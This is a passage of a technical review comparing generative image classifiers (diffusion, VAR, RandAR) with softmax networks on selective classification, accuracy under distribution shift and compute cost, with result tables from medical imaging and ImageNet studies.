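| Diffusion, U-Net from scratch | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Diffusion, DiT from scratch | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion did about as well as the transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B) but trailed ResNet-50 by 6.6 points on CheXpert. Without fine-tuning, it did worse than guessing.

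The entropy of the vote shares also serves as the confidence score. With two classes, a split of 90 to 10 percent has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a split of 60 to 40 has 0.67, so the classifier rejects the images with the closest votes first. After rejecting the most uncertain 45 percent of images, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion was 95 percent accurate on CheXpert and 100 percent on ISIC.

On CheXpert, the classifier got about 306 test images wrong at full coverage. At 55 percent coverage, it accepted 1,122 images and got about 56 of them wrong. Rejection thus removed 82 percent of the errors, but also about 670 correct answers. A perfect ordering, with every correct answer ranked ahead of every error, would have given 100 percent accuracy at any coverage up to 85 percent. Even with that ordering, the classifier would have to reject at least 7.2 percent of the X-rays to match ResNet-50's accuracy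 at full coverage.

Favero and colleagues ran this rejection test only on the diffusion models, so it is unclear whether ranking answers by their votes works better than ranking them by softmax response. If the 45 percent of images on which ResNet-50 was least confident also contained 82 percent of its errors, it would be 97.2 percent accurate on the rest. It would match the diffusion classifier's 95 percent if those images contained only 67 percent of its errors, compared with the 45 percent that random rejection would remove.

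The perfect score on ISIC is based on about 560 images, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.5 percent. Softmax networks can also reach zero errors by abstaining. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, the source of the digit comparison, a CNN makes no errors on ordinary MNIST digits at about 90 percent coverage, although digits are an easier task.

Neither medical test included unknown classes. An X-ray that shows a different disease and no effusion belongs to neither of the two CheXpert classes, and the vote entropy might not flag it, because all 501 draws could favour the same wrong label.

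The paper's posterior formula omits the minus sign before the errors and puts the sum over classes inside the exponential. For two classes with errors of 1.0 and 1.2, it would give probabilities of 0.30 and 0.37, although the first class fits better. The correct values are 0.55 and 0.45. In both the text and the pseudocode, the classifier chooses the class with the smallest error, so the mistake should not affect the results.

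### Better accuracy on shifted inputs

Much of the recent interest in generative classifiers comes from their accuracy on shifted inputs. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared them with discriminative networks on five datasets where an easy but unreliable clue predicts the label in training. In Waterbirds, for example, the clue is the background. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the clue is gender, because few of the blond people pictured are men.

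A discriminative network can fit most training examples using only a clue that correlates with the label. Its loss on those examples is then low, so they do little to make it learn anything else. A generative model has to model the whole input, including the features that determine the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models for images and an autoregressive language model for text. The language model predicts a comment word by word after a marker for the class.

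For the discriminative classifier, the table shows the best result among four training methods, three of which are designed to handle misleading cues or unbalanced classes. Shifted accuracy is measured on new conditions, on the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy, or on both. The last column gives the coverage above which the generative classifier's higher accuracy guarantees that it has lower risk than the discriminative classifier on shifted inputs, provided that rejecting inputs never raises the generative classifier's risk.

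| Dataset | Familiar, discriminative | Familiar, generative | Shifted, discriminative | Shifted, generative | Generative ahead above coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 0.99 |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 0.86 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 0.89 |
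| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 0.95 |

The generative classifiers were more accurate under shift on all five datasets and more accurate on familiar data on three of them. Their lead ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA.

An additional test on CivilComments changed only the training objective, keeping the architecture and number of parameters fixed. A model trained to predict the label from the text had 91.4 percent accuracy on familiar data and 35.7 percent on the worst group. Training it to also predict the text, without the label, barely changed either figure. A model trained to predict the text given the label had 79.8 percent accuracy on familiar data and 61.4 percent on the worst group. The improvement on the worst group therefore came from modelling the inputs of each class, not from modelling inputs in general.

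Generative classifiers do not always outperform discriminative ones. In a simulation with Gaussian features, a linear generative classifier learned to ignore a misleading feature from as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when the standard deviation of the reliable feature was increased from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

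### Why these gains are not evidence about abstention

Higher accuracy under shift lowers the risk at high coverage, as the last column of the table indicates, but it does not show whether a classifier is less confident in its wrong answers. The generative classifier misclassifies 20.6 percent of the worst group in Waterbirds. If it is as confident about those birds as about the rest of the group, its risk on the group stays at 0.206 at every coverage. The discriminative network gets only about a third of the group right, but if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, it would make no errors at a coverage of 0.3.

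A single threshold also applies to all inputs, so coverage within a group can differ greatly from overall coverage. If two classifiers each answer for 80 percent of all photographs, one might answer for 70 percent of the worst group and the other for only 20 percent. The accuracies in the table do not measure these differences.

Density-based rejection could cancel the benefit of the classifier's accuracy on sketches. A model trained on photographs may assign sketches an unusual density, and if the rule rejected every sketch for that reason, the classifier would never label one.

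The gains do not extend to every kind of shift either. Zimmermann and colleagues found that their classifier was 76.2 percent accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.4 percent for a softmax network. But their model was trained to remove noise, which gives it an advantage on noisy images. When they excluded the corruptions that add noise, their classifier was 75.7 percent accurate and the softmax network 80.2 percent.

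Li and colleagues saw the clearest benefit on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Their diffusion classifier classified 30.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 20.8 percent for the best softmax network, a ViT-B/16. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unexpected places, the ViT-B/16 did better, with 39.9 percent correct compared with 33.9 percent for the diffusion classifier. They acknowledge that a diffusion classifier may do better on ImageNet-A partly because its mistakes differ from those of the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

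### Autoregressive image classifiers

An autoregressive model divides an image into discrete tokens and predicts the probability of each from the ones before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the token sequence. Computing it takes one run of the network per class, while a diffusion model needs dozens or hundreds. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao used a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which predicts a coarse version of the image first and then increasingly fine ones.

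The plain autoregressive classifier was much less accurate than a diffusion classifier, partly because its likelihoods were unstable. A perturbation too small to see changed 69 percent of an image's tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the likelihood over several slightly perturbed copies. They also fine-tuned the model to raise the likelihood of images under their correct label and lower it under wrong ones.

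The table gives some of their results on 100 ImageNet classes and four shifted sets. Accuracy is in percent, and compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per image.

| Classifier | Cost | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Artistic renditions (R) | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.9 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 21.7 |
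| Diffusion, two stages | 415,056 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 16.2 |
| VAR, plain | 14,105 | 83.3 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 10.3 |
| VAR, improved | 4,649 | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 |

The improved VAR classifier came within a percentage point of the diffusion classifier's accuracy on ImageNet with about a ninetieth of the computation. It was less accurate than ResNet-50 on every shifted set in the table except ImageNet-A. The diffusion classifier did much better on sketches, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of robustness comes from training on noisy images, not from the generative objective. Each shifted set had only about 1,000 images, so the diffusion classifier's small lead over ViT-B/16 on sketches could be due to chance.

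One of their baselines looks unreliable. They report 51.1 percent for Mackowiak and colleagues' flow with $\beta=1$ when it chooses among 100 classes, but that flow was 67.3 percent accurate when choosing among all 1,000, which should be harder.

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, blamed the fixed order in which most autoregressive models read an image. They used RandAR, a model that can predict the tokens in any order, and averaged the log-likelihood over up to 20 random orders $\pi_k$:

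$$\log p(x\mid c)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(x\mid\pi_k,c)$$

Sudakov and colleagues found that a model with a fixed row-by-row order was 70.1 percent accurate on ImageNet, while the any-order model was 67.0 percent accurate with one random order, 75.9 percent with five and 76.9 percent with 20. A token was most informative about the class when the model had already seen about 70 of the 256 tokens. The researchers suggest that later tokens contribute less because the model can predict them from their neighbours, much as flows predict pixels from nearby ones regardless of what the image shows.

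The next table compares their largest model with others of similar size, all trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 learns features from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier predicts the class from those features.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 15.3% |
| VAR, improved | 71.9% | 25.9% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
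| RandAR, many orders | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 23.3% |

RandAR beat the diffusion classifier on all four sets, including sketches. Because RandAR is not trained on noisy images, this result weakens the suggestion that robustness to such shifts requires that training. RandAR's accuracy also rose with model size, from 78.0 to 81.3 percent, whereas the accuracy of a plain VAR model fell from 65.6 to 63.0 percent. Not all autoregressive models therefore have the conflict between image quality and accuracy found in larger VAR models.

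At full coverage, DINOv2 is 1.4 points more accurate than RandAR, so its risk is guaranteed to be lower only when coverage is above about 98 percent. Below that, which model has the lower risk depends on how each ranks its answers by confidence. Agreement among the 20 orders would be a natural confidence score for RandAR, like the votes in the medical study, but Sudakov and colleagues compare classifiers by their accuracy at full coverage.

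### The cost of one answer

Unlike a softmax network, all of these classifiers must evaluate every class separately. In the medical study, which had only two classes, classifying one image with 501 noise draws took 3.72 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. At that speed, the 2,040 test X-rays take about two hours. At the same rate per class, one image from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would take about half an hour.

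Li and colleagues save time by discarding unlikely classes early. On photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, their classifier tests each breed with 25 noise draws, then tests the five with the lowest errors with 225 more. This reduces the number of predictions from 9,250 to 2,050, which take 18 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Classifying an image into ImageNet's 1,000 classes with Stable Diffusion still takes about 1,000 seconds. *BiGain* (2026), a method for compressing the tokens that a diffusion model processes, uses the same staged elimination for classification.

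Early elimination works well for picking the best class, but a selective classifier also needs a reliable confidence score. If the first 25 draws eliminate the correct class, later draws cannot restore it, and the classifier may confidently choose a wrong one. The errors of eliminated classes are also estimated from fewer draws, so they add noise to any posterior that includes them.

Li and colleagues list other ways to speed up the process. Halving the image's width and height makes each prediction at least four times faster. A weak softmax network can also rule out clearly wrong classes first, which improved accuracy as well. A faster image generator does not necessarily help. Chen and colleagues tried MeanFlow, which can generate images in very few steps, and it reached 50.3 percent accuracy on 100 classes with 25 draws, compared with 86.3 percent for an ordinary diffusion model.

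Autoregressive models have reduced computation the most so far. In Sudakov and colleagues' tests, RandAR with many orders needed up to 25 times less computation than diffusion classifiers. The improved VAR classifier saves computation by using only the coarse versions of the image to choose ten candidate classes, but it still needs about 1,100 times as much as a ResNet-50.

### The missing comparison

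No study since the 2017 digit experiment, including work published in 2026, appears to have plotted risk-coverage curves for a deep generative classifier and a softmax network together. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) observes that research on diffusion classifiers has focused on accuracy rather than systematic failures. Detavernier and De Bock tested rejection in 2026, but only with generative classifiers on tabular data.

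Discriminative networks that can abstain have already been used on chest X-rays. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) describes several methods, including a Bayesian CNN that estimates its uncertainty when classifying X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Favero and colleagues have trained both generative and discriminative classifiers on the same data, so they could draw the missing curve for CheXpert by ranking ResNet-50's test predictions by softmax response.
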